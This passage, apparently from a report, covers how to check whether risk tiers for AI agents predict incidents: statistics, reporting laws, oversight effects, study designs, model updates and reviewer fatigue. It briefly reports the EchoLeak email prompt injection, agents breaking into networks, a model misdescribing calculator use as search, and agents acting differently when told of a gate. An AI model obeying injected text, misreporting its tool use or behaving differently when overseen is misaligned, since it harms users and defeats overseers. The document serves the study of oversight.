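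These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tiers are equal in size and that incidents happen independently. A useful high tier is small. If it holds a tenth of all agent-months, the study needs about 16,600 agent-months in the high tier and 149,000 in the other, three and a half times the previous total. Incidents may also repeat. Four of the six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies were repeats of a single exercise. With similar repetition in ordinary use, 71 incidents would provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. If each underlying fault always caused three incidents, the study would need three times as many agent-months.

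Some tiers will have no incidents. For these, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the incident rate. If the true rate is *r* per agent-month, the chance of no incidents in *n* agent-months is about e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is 3, so the upper 95% limit for the rate is 3/*n*.

Suppose the high tier has no incidents in 500 agent-months and the low tier has 20 in 20,000. This is too little data to show that the high tier is safer. The 95% upper confidence limit for its rate is 6 incidents per 1,000 agent-months, six times the low tier's observed rate. Even if the high tier's true rate were twice the low tier's observed rate, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no incidents in 500 agent-months.

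Testing whether tiers predict more serious harms would take more data than researchers could realistically collect. If one incident in 20 costs more than $10,000, a test on those incidents alone needs 20 times the exposure, or 470,000 agent-months in each tier. To show that catastrophes happen less than once per million agent-months, researchers would need to observe 3 million agent-months without one, which is equivalent to 250,000 agents running for a year. Few of those agents would keep the same model and permissions for the whole year.

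Organisations can therefore test whether their tiers predict double payments and deleted files, but not whether they predict disasters. Predicting the smaller incidents is only weak evidence that the tiers would predict disasters too. A scheme that ranks agents well by how often they pay the wrong customer could still rank them badly by how likely they are to leak every customer's records, because the two harms depend on different permissions. For the rarest harms, organisations have to base the tier on an analysis of how the harm could happen.

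### Model, tools, operator or user

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice. The payment tool reported an error although the money had gone through, and the agent tried again without checking the account. The retailer, which operates the agent, had never switched on the duplicate check, and the customer had sent the same complaint twice. The model, the tool, the operator and the user all contributed.

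The dataset should have a separate yes-or-no column for each of the four causes, since two investigators who had to choose a single cause might well choose differently. The main test should still count every incident, because the retailer loses the money whoever was at fault. If researchers drop the incidents that "the user caused", the result depends on opinions about blame. An investigator who knows that an agent was high-tier may be quicker to blame it, so whoever assigns the causes shouldn't see the tier.

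Ezell and colleagues sort causes in more detail, using three categories. *System factors* are built into the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues borrow this approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to supervision and company practice. In the refund case, the false error message is a contextual factor, the missing duplicate check is a system factor and the hasty second attempt is a cognitive error.

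Public information is often too limited to establish why an agent caused an incident. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public accounts don't show why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a description of Microsoft's defences.

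Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that incident reports contain:

- the exact versions of the model and the system, with settings such as the random seed that help others reproduce the event
- the parts of the activity log that aren't sensitive, or a redacted copy
- each tool's version, the actions it allows, the data or services it reaches, and whether it needs a password or key

Developers and deployers would also keep complete inputs and outputs with timestamps and anonymised session numbers, records of how the agent gained access to each tool, and a history of changes to the system. They would give these records to investigators on request.

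These reports would give the model version, the permissions and the causes. They have no field for the tier or for exposure, because each report is meant to explain a single event. But the complete logs also cover sessions where nothing went wrong, so a company that kept them could use them to count its exposure.

The company would have to keep its logs long enough. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's intrusion into the Australian statistics portal, so logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more severe. This is sensible for investigations, but in a test of tiers a company would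 find more old incidents in the high tier simply because it had kept those logs for longer.

### Near misses as a substitute

Near misses are more common than incidents, so a study that counted them would need less data. If there were 30 near misses for each incident, the study could detect a doubling of the rate with about 780 agent-months in each tier instead of 23,500. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Two difficulties could prevent near misses from replacing incidents in a test of agent tiers.

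Near-miss counts can mislead because oversight turns incidents into near misses. Suppose a retailer's two refund agents each attempt 100 wrong payments a year. A clerk checks the first agent's work and stops 90 of them, while nobody checks the second. The first agent has 90 near misses and 10 incidents, and the second has no near misses and 100 incidents. Ranking the agents by near misses would put them in the wrong order. Counting every wrong attempt, whether or not someone stopped it, gives 100 for both, but the retailer would have to audit a sample of the second agent's payments to estimate its total.

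Near misses may also lead to incidents more often in one tier than in another. Suppose low-tier agents have 30 near misses for each incident, and high-tier agents have only 10 because their mistakes take effect faster. If each tier had 60 near misses, the low tier would have two incidents and the high tier six. A test based on near misses would show no difference between the tiers, even though the high tier had three times as many incidents.

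Before using near misses in place of incidents, a company would therefore have to show that deployments with more near misses in one half of the year have more incidents in the next half, given similar exposure and oversight. It would also have to show that the gap between tiers is about the same for near misses as for incidents. Both checks require a dataset with plenty of incidents, so near misses can't replace incidents in the first study. They could make later studies much easier, as long as those studies concern the same kinds of harm, because how often a clerk catches duplicate refunds is little evidence about the risk of a data leak.

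### What reporting laws collect

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed incident-reporting laws. These laws could eventually produce a large set of incident reports, but the published requirements don't provide matching exposure data.

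Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* notice (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before those dates.

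The threshold for a serious incident is high. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A double refund of $140 would not qualify. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the reporting deadlines start once the provider has established a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Harm that nobody traces to an agent will therefore not appear in the reports.

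The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the software version, the possible root causes and the estimated number of users affected. The provider must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. The form has no field for the original rating, the system's permissions, near misses or the amount of use. Without the amount of use, 400 affected users could be all of a system's users or one in 10,000.

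Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The template for these reports is somewhat better for this purpose because it includes patterns from monitoring, such as individual or aggregate data on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But providers fill it in only after a serious incident, so the data leave out near misses from models that have had none.

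Events without clear harm can also go unreported. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case in which nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for a model that only behaves in unintended ways. Article 55 of the AI Act also applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a model it had never released. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

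California's SB 53, already in force, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If the count rose from 12 one year to 24 the next, readers couldn't tell whether the models had become more dangerous or people had used them twice as much.

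New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They argue that the Hugging Face break-in may not have met that test, and that even a mandatory report would need little more than a date and a brief summary.

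SB 53 requires large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal for these summaries, which are confidential. Each summary provides a dated judgement of risk, which a test of tiers needs and incident reports lack. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risk from internal use, and such incidents are too rare to check the judgements against.

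California may soon require wider incident reporting. The Governor announced recommendations for it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), though these are still proposals. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, also concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Wider reporting would add incidents to the data, but regulators would also need each company to file its agent-months or tool calls by tier, including for periods without incidents. Without such a rule, the first full dataset will most likely come from companies that run thousands of their own agents, because they already have the tiers, logs and loss records in one place.

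## How to validate a tier when oversight changes the outcome

Even a company with complete records on thousands of agents can't test its tiers just by comparing their incident rates. The tier determines how closely people watch an agent, and that affects both how many incidents happen and how many of them anyone notices.

Suppose a company has 1,000 high-tier deployments and 9,000 low-tier ones. Without reviewers, 5% of the high-tier deployments and 1% of the low-tier ones would have an incident within a year. The company assigns reviewers to the high tier, and they prevent 80% of its incidents.

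| | High tier | Low tier | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with nobody watching | 50 (5%) | 90 (1%) | 0.63 |
| Incidents with reviewers on the high tier | 10 (1%) | 90 (1%) | 0.50 |

The company's records contain only the second row, in which the tiers predict no better than chance. If managers concluded that the tiers were useless and removed the reviewers, the company would have 40 more incidents a year. If the reviewers had prevented 90% of incidents, the high tier would have looked safer than the low tier.

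The observed rate combines two unknown numbers:

observed rate = untended rate × (1 − share prevented)

If the observed incident rate is 1%, the rate without oversight could be 5% with oversight preventing 80% of incidents, 2% with oversight preventing half, or 1% with oversight preventing none. More data of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise, but wouldn't show which of these explanations is correct.

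Doctors have the same difficulty. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, blood pressure doesn't fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

A drop in a tier scheme's measured performance can therefore be a sign that oversight is working. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two risk groups and one treatment, which matches a scheme with two tiers. By its results, if a company that used to watch none of its agents starts watching the high tier, a fall in the area under the curve means that the oversight helped, and a rise means that it did harm. If the company used to watch every agent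 and stops watching the low tier, a fall means that the withdrawal caused incidents there. These rules hold only if the mix of agents stays the same. Applying them to agents also requires that people find incidents equally well before and after the change.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model is useless for making decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it. If a company expects incidents in 5% of high-tier deployments and still finds 5% after assigning reviewers, the reviewers have not reduced the incident rate.

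### Closer watching finds more incidents

Unequal detection causes the opposite error. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of the incidents in the high tier, where they read the logs, and 30% of those in the low tier. Both tiers in the example really have a 1% incident rate once the reviewers are at work, but the company records 0.9% and 0.3%, so the high tier seems three times as risky. The medical device recalls may contain the same distortion. The recorded ratio between the tiers is a product of three factors:

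recorded ratio = ratio of untended rates × (1 − share prevented) × ratio of detection rates

In this example the product is 5 × 0.2 × 3 = 3. A tier that does not predict risk, with reviewers who prevent nothing but notice three times as many incidents, would also give 1 × 1 × 3 = 3.

A company can correct for uneven detection by auditing a random sample of deployments from each tier equally closely, using auditors who don't know the tier. If an audit of 1,000 low-tier deployments finds ten incidents and the company's records contain only three of them, its usual monitoring catches about 30% of incidents in that tier. Reports from people outside the company depend less on its reviewers, but they also miss incidents. For example, customers are less likely to report a duplicate refund than a missing one.

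Adding predictors doesn't solve the problem, and it can make a risk model worse when incidents are detected unequally. This contradicts a common view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that extra data will either improve a model or leave it no worse. For example, if a company fits a model to its recorded incidents and includes hours of log review as a predictor, the model will rate the most reviewed agents as the most dangerous. The company will then assign its reviewers to the agents they already watch.

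### What ordinary records leave open

Some outcomes are never observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and uses bail as its example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to return. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the same problem occurs in many decisions that screen people in or out.

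*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check a model's decision to refuse a loan that the loan officers had approved, because the company knew whether the borrower repaid. If the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels from intervention effects, in which a decision changes the outcome and researchers see the result of only one possible decision. Agent tiers can cause both. If a company refuses to launch a deployment because of its tier, the labels are selective because there is no outcome to study. If the company launches it under supervision, there is an intervention effect, and researchers can't observe what would have happened without supervision.

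Statisticians can sometimes estimate what would have happened without oversight by comparing similar cases that received different decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets two conditions for getting a single estimate this way. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of each decision. A strict tier rule breaks the second condition because it leaves no unwatched high-tier agents to compare with the watched ones. Exceptions usually break the first. If a manager exempts 100 of 1,000 high-tier agents from oversight because careful teams run them, the incident rate among those 100 is poor evidence of what the rate among the other 900 would be without oversight.

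When these conditions fail, the records can still give a range for the incident rate without intervention. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 high-tier deployments had an incident, and that reviewers stepped in at least once in 60 of the others. If none of those 60 would have had an incident without the reviewers, the rate is 1%. If all of them would have, it is 7%. The high tier could be anywhere from no riskier than the low tier to seven times as risky. In D'Amour's lending example, the range likewise widens with the share of applicants whom the officers refused but the model would have accepted.

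A company can narrow the range by examining what its reviewers stopped. If investigators find that 40 of the 60 interventions blocked a payment that was clearly wrong, the incident rate without reviewers is probably between 5% and 7%. This assumes that the agent wouldn't have corrected itself and that it behaves the same way with or without a reviewer. It also requires reviewers to record both that they stopped the agent and what it was about to do.

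### Four study designs

Better evidence requires a comparison in which the tier and the oversight don't always change together.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record tiers without acting on them | Incident rates by tier under equal oversight | High-tier agents get no extra oversight during the study |
| Vary oversight at random | Both the untended rates and the share that oversight prevents | Extra incidents among agents that get less oversight |
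| Compare agents just above and below a cut-off | What the extra oversight prevents near the cut-off | Little beyond the analysis, but it needs many agents with similar scores |
| Test on later periods | Whether earlier tiers rank agents by later incidents | Waiting for the incidents |

The most direct way to test whether tiers predict incidents is to record the tiers without acting on them. Prime Video's engineers plan such a trial for their code changes. A company that already acts on its tiers can still record a second scheme's scores. For example, a company that sets oversight by TrustX ARC tier could also calculate each agent's *Recursive Governance* score. Agents in the high TrustX ARC tier all get the same oversight, so the company can check whether those with higher scores have more incidents. The result would show whether the second scheme adds information, but not whether the TrustX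 ARC tiers predict incidents.

The company can even apply the second scheme to old deployments if it kept the inputs. D'Amour points out that researchers can run an automated system on past cases but can't find out what a person would have decided in a case that person never saw.

A company can learn more by assigning oversight at random. In a hypothetical trial, the company has 2,000 agents in each tier and randomly assigns half of each tier to close oversight.

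| | Incidents under light oversight | Incidents under close oversight | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Low tier | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The incidents under light oversight show whether the tier predicts incidents. The last column shows where reviewers help most, which may not be the more dangerous tier. If high-tier agents did their damage in seconds, as the PocketOS agent did, reviewers might prevent only five of the 50 incidents. Reviewers would then be more useful in the low tier, even though the high tier was five times as dangerous.

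A trial comparing close and light oversight needs separate staff for each. Otherwise, reviewers with fewer agents to watch closely may spend the saved time on the agents under light oversight, which would make the effect of close oversight look smaller than it is. Meta's trial of stricter review for risky code changes used random assignment, but it reported risk scores instead of incidents.

A company's oversight may already include some unplanned random variation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on research in which bail cases reached strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. A shift rota can assign refunds to clerks in the same way. Suppose two clerks each see 10,000 refunds. The lenient clerk stops 100 and lets 90 wrong ones through, while the strict clerk stops 300 and lets 40 through. The strict clerk's extra 200 stops prevented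 about 50 wrong refunds, or one for every four extra stops. This comparison takes almost no extra work, but it gives no information about refunds that both clerks would stop.

The cut-off comparison uses agents that are nearly identical but fall in different tiers. Under *Recursive Governance*, an agent with an impact of 9, an autonomy of 4 and 17 tool points scores 28.4, which is medium risk. The same agent with one more internal lookup, worth half a point, scores 28.6, which is high risk. The lookup hardly changes the danger, so any large difference in incidents across many such pairs probably comes from the difference in oversight. If incident rates were 4% just below the cut-off and 1.5% just above it, the extra oversight would prevent about 60% of incidents there.

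That figure may not apply to agents with much higher scores. Owners can also spoil the comparison by removing a lookup to avoid the high tier, so an unusually large number of agents at 28.4 would be a warning sign. The comparison doesn't work for TrustX ARC, because a single top rating separates its high tier from the rest, and an agent with full authority to make payments is very different from one that can only edit content.

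Testing on later periods means assigning the tiers in January, then counting incidents from February onward. This keeps managers' reactions to an incident out of the prediction, and it avoids the inflated results that random splits gave some change risk models. But reviewers who prevent 80% of high-tier incidents in January will probably do so in June too, so the later data have the same distortion. Testing on later periods works best alongside one of the other designs.

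### When a company may withhold oversight

A randomized trial causes incidents that reviewers would have prevented. In the example above, the high-tier agents under light oversight had 40 more incidents than those under close oversight. If each was a $140 refund paid twice, the company would lose $5,600 and no customer would be worse off. Leaks of medical records, however, would harm patients who never agreed to take part in the trial.

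Randomly withdrawing oversight is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm and the company running the trial bears it. The company should also decide in advance how many incidents would end the trial early. The results of such a trial will apply mainly to other low-stakes agents.

A company can run a trial of oversight without removing it from any agent. For example, it can add reviewers to randomly chosen low-tier agents to measure how many incidents oversight prevents in that tier. If it has enough reviewers for only half of the agents that qualify, it can choose that half at random, since the other half would not have had reviewers anyway.

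Another option is to randomly choose which reviewers see the tier and leave the final decisions to them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) uses a similar trial, which randomises whether the decision-maker sees an AI recommendation while a human makes every final decision. For agents, such a trial would show whether knowing the tier improves reviewers' decisions. It would give only a range for what would happen if the tier alone decided which actions went ahead.

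Never running a trial can also harm people. If most preventable incidents are in the low tier, a company that only watches the high tier will unknowingly leave the same people exposed every year. For severe harms, though, this risk doesn't justify removing a safeguard to run a trial, so the company has to rely on simulations and past records.

### OpenAI's forecasts of model behaviour

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting how a new chat model will behave and then scoring the forecast against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It works in four steps:

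1. Take real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

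The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test did so in seven (54%).

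Those 13 cases are all types of forbidden content, from three launches combined. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no bad replies from either model and so predicted no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. This narrower gap may be a better guide for deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change most.

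A simpler forecast is that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it did no better overall on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, was too low by a factor of about three.

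Most of the largest forecasting errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real system. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, which kept the users the same. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real system would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

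Williams and colleagues recorded their forecasts in a way that is a good example to follow when validating tiers. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then revised them after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting these mistakes made the simulation look worse by comparison, and the paper reports the results from before and after the corrections. A company could register an expected incident rate for each tier in January and score it in December. It should also check whether the tiers predict incidents better than each deployment's own record from the year before.

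These forecasts are for single chat replies, not incidents per agent deployment. A reply that misdescribes a tool harms nobody unless someone relies on it, and one deployment may produce thousands of replies. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. But the retailer's refund agent made 36,000 tool calls a month, and a behaviour that occurred once in 200,000 calls would have about a one in six chance of appearing each month.

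OpenAI has also tried the method on coding agents, using 120,000 records of work by its employees' agents. A language model imitated the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. When the imitating model had the original session, the code and other records, another model could tell real sessions from simulated ones about half the time, no better than guessing. Simulated and real rates of misbehaviour were also similar for GPT-5.4. These results suggest that the simulation is realistic, but they don't test a forecast for a new agent.

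### What logs can settle about a changed safeguard

A company may want to know how changing the oversight of an agent it already runs would affect that agent. Zhao and colleagues faced this question in their October 2026 AGENT-RISK study about the two gates that refused risky commands in a sandbox.

The log showed the outcome of every run in which a gate would have refused nothing, but not how the other runs would have ended with the gate in place. The researchers had decided to approve a gate only if they could show that at most 25% of runs would cause harm and at least 37% would succeed.

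| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rates that fit the log | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate from targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Rejected | Approved |

Both ranges from the log include 25%, so the 7,200 logged runs couldn't settle either decision, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Restarting only the runs with a refusal settled both decisions and took 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live. The shortcut of counting each refusal as the end of the run puts the first gate's harm rate just below 25%, so the researchers would have wrongly approved it.

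A log can also be inconclusive because it doesn't record which step caused harm. Suppose a gate would have ended a run at the third command. If the log records only that the run caused harm, nobody can tell whether the harm came from the second command, which would still have run, or from the fourth, which the gate would have prevented. In a test on 300 runs, the best upper bound on the harm rate under one such gate was 6.4% with logs that recorded harm at each step and 15.9% with logs that didn't.

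Validating a tier usually requires using logs from deployments with more oversight to predict what would happen with less. Zhao and colleagues point out that logs recorded under a strict gate can't show what would happen under a looser one, because the agent would continue past the point where the strict gate intervened. They recommend recording logs under the most permissive gate that is safe.

A company whose reviewers already stop high-tier agents could save a copy of the agent's working environment at each intervention. It could later restart the agent from that copy in a sandbox, where no customer is at risk, and let the blocked action go ahead. The share of restarts that end in harm would estimate how often the reviewers had prevented harm. This would be practical for a coding agent whose files are easy to copy, but less so for an agent that negotiates with people.

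The estimate would be wrong if the agent behaved differently when it expected a reviewer. When Zhao and colleagues told their agent about a gate, it abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from the logs of unannounced conditions. They used fairly small models that weren't trying to evade oversight, so the method may work less well with an agent that recognises a test.

### How a model update makes a tier out of date

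*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model eventually goes out of date because patients and treatments change. An agent can change much more suddenly, when its underlying model is updated. If the retailer replaces the model behind its refund agent but keeps the same tools, permissions and payment limit, a tier based on those won't change, even though the retailer is in effect running a different agent.

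Zero Energy, a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how large the change can be. It simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while its two successors did so in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

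AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. They still matter for tiers that depend on containment. An assessor might put an agent in the low tier because a well-defended network separates it from the company's customer data. In this test, such a network stopped Sol but failed against both Astra models. An assessor who had only a list of permissions would see no difference between Sol and the Astra models.

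An update can also make an agent safer. On the hard challenges in a separate set of hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time and Sol 17%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Multiplying the chance of agreeing to help by the chance of success gives about 7% for Sol (0.41 × 0.17) and 3% for Astra (0.085 × 0.39). Using the Zero Energy success rates gives 0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. These products aren't risk estimates, because they combine numbers from different tests, but they show how the same update could lower the risk for one kind of task and raise it for another.

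In OpenAI's chat data, most updates seem to change behaviour only a little, and a few seem to change it a lot. Williams and colleagues found that the typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, but the behaviours that varied most did so more between models. Hateful content, for example, appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, then in 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 for the next three models. Some of the variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions.

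An old model's logs are little help in predicting what a new model will do. When Zhao and colleagues gave a model the same inputs and random seeds as in its logged runs, it reproduced every run. A newer model reproduced none of the 99 runs they tried, so estimating its harm rate would have required new evidence, such as runs from the beginning.

A company can measure an update's effect by giving the new model to a random half of its deployments a month before the rest. The tiers, permissions and oversight would be similar in both halves, so a clear difference in incidents would probably come from the model. Since the company was going to update anyway, the delay is a minor drawback, and it protects the half that waits if the new model turns out to be worse.

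Frequent updates leave little time to collect incidents for each model. The four models in OpenAI's study spanned about seven months, while a company with 50 agents in each tier might need decades to detect a doubling of the incident rate. Companies can still combine data from several models if they compare the tiers separately under each one. Suppose that, under equal oversight, the high and low tiers have incident rates of 5% and 1% with the old model and 2% and 0.4% with the new one. The company would have to correct its stated rates, but the ranking of the tiers would stay the same. If both new rates were 1%, the old results would no longer justify the tiers, and the company would have to reassess every deployment that uses the new model.

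## What wrong tiers do to oversight

A company has to choose which agents its reviewers will watch before it has enough incidents to test its tiers. A hypothetical staffing model illustrates how much a bad choice can weaken oversight.

### One company, four ways to choose

The company runs 1,000 agents. Of these, 100 are risky, with a 10% chance of an incident each year, and the other 900 have a 0.5% chance. If every agent gets only basic checks, such as a monthly look at its logs, the company expects 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 incidents a year. It can afford close oversight for 200 agents, which prevents 80% of their incidents:

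incidents left = 14.5 − 0.8 × (0.10 × risky agents watched + 0.005 × other agents watched)

| How the company chooses | Risky agents watched | Incidents left | Incidents left if the other agents lose their basic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tier | 100 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| Tier that finds 60 of the risky agents | 60 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Random choice | 20 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| 700 agents rated high, same effort spread over all of them | 100, thinly | 11.5 | 13.0 |

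The crowded tier in the last row contains every risky agent, but focusing oversight on it prevents only slightly more incidents than choosing agents at random. Each of its 700 agents gets two sevenths of the attention that close oversight needs, so about 23% of incidents are prevented. Rules that rate an agent by its worst single score can easily produce a tier this large.

A company gains far more from finding the risky agents than from hiring more reviewers. Replacing a safer agent in the high tier with a risky one prevents 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.005) = 0.076 incidents a year. A company whose high tier includes 60 of the 100 risky agents could match the perfect tier by swapping in the other 40. To prevent as many incidents without improving the tier, it would have to watch about 390 more agents, picked at random from the low tier, and nearly triple its reviewing staff.

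These results assume that all incidents do equal harm, that oversight works equally well on both kinds of agent, and that the benefit of oversight is proportional to the effort. The last assumption matters most for the crowded tier. If the benefit rose with the square root of the effort, so that a quarter of the effort gave half of the benefit, the crowded tier would leave 8.9 incidents, slightly fewer than the tier that includes 60 risky agents. If reviewers prevented nothing when they had less than half the time they needed, the crowded tier would leave all 14.5 incidents.

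The last column assumes that the company also stops its basic checks on the low tier, and that incident rates there double. With the tier that includes 60 risky agents, 16.9 incidents then remain, more than with basic checks alone. A rise of about 70% in the low tier's rates would cancel the benefit of close oversight. The crowded high tier does better because none of the risky agents lose their checks. It therefore gives reviewers little help in deciding where to look, but it is fairly safe to use for deciding which agents can go without review.

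### Risky agents left unwatched

In the staffing model, the 40 risky agents that the imperfect tier misses cause 4 of the 9.1 remaining incidents. A company rarely learns how many risky agents it has missed, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has data on a similar label, used for IT changes at financial firms. It analysed more than a million changes from 2019. According to the legal news service Out-Law, 1.6% of changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those classed as "major".

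The label had some predictive value, though firms presumably reviewed major changes more closely, which may have reduced it. But major changes caused only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or 19%. A firm that carefully reviewed only major changes would have given little attention to the changes that caused the other 81%.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Close oversight often means that a person approves an agent's actions one at a time. Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

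Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

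In an experiment described in the same post, Anthropic tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so people at work may be more careful.

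If reviewers in the staffing model prevented only 13.6% of incidents, even perfect tiers would leave 13.1 incidents. Reviewers who prevented 80% would leave fewer, even if they watched agents chosen at random. Spotting one planted command is a different task from overseeing an agent for a year, but a company that improves its tiers and ignores its reviewers' workload could easily be working on the smaller problem.

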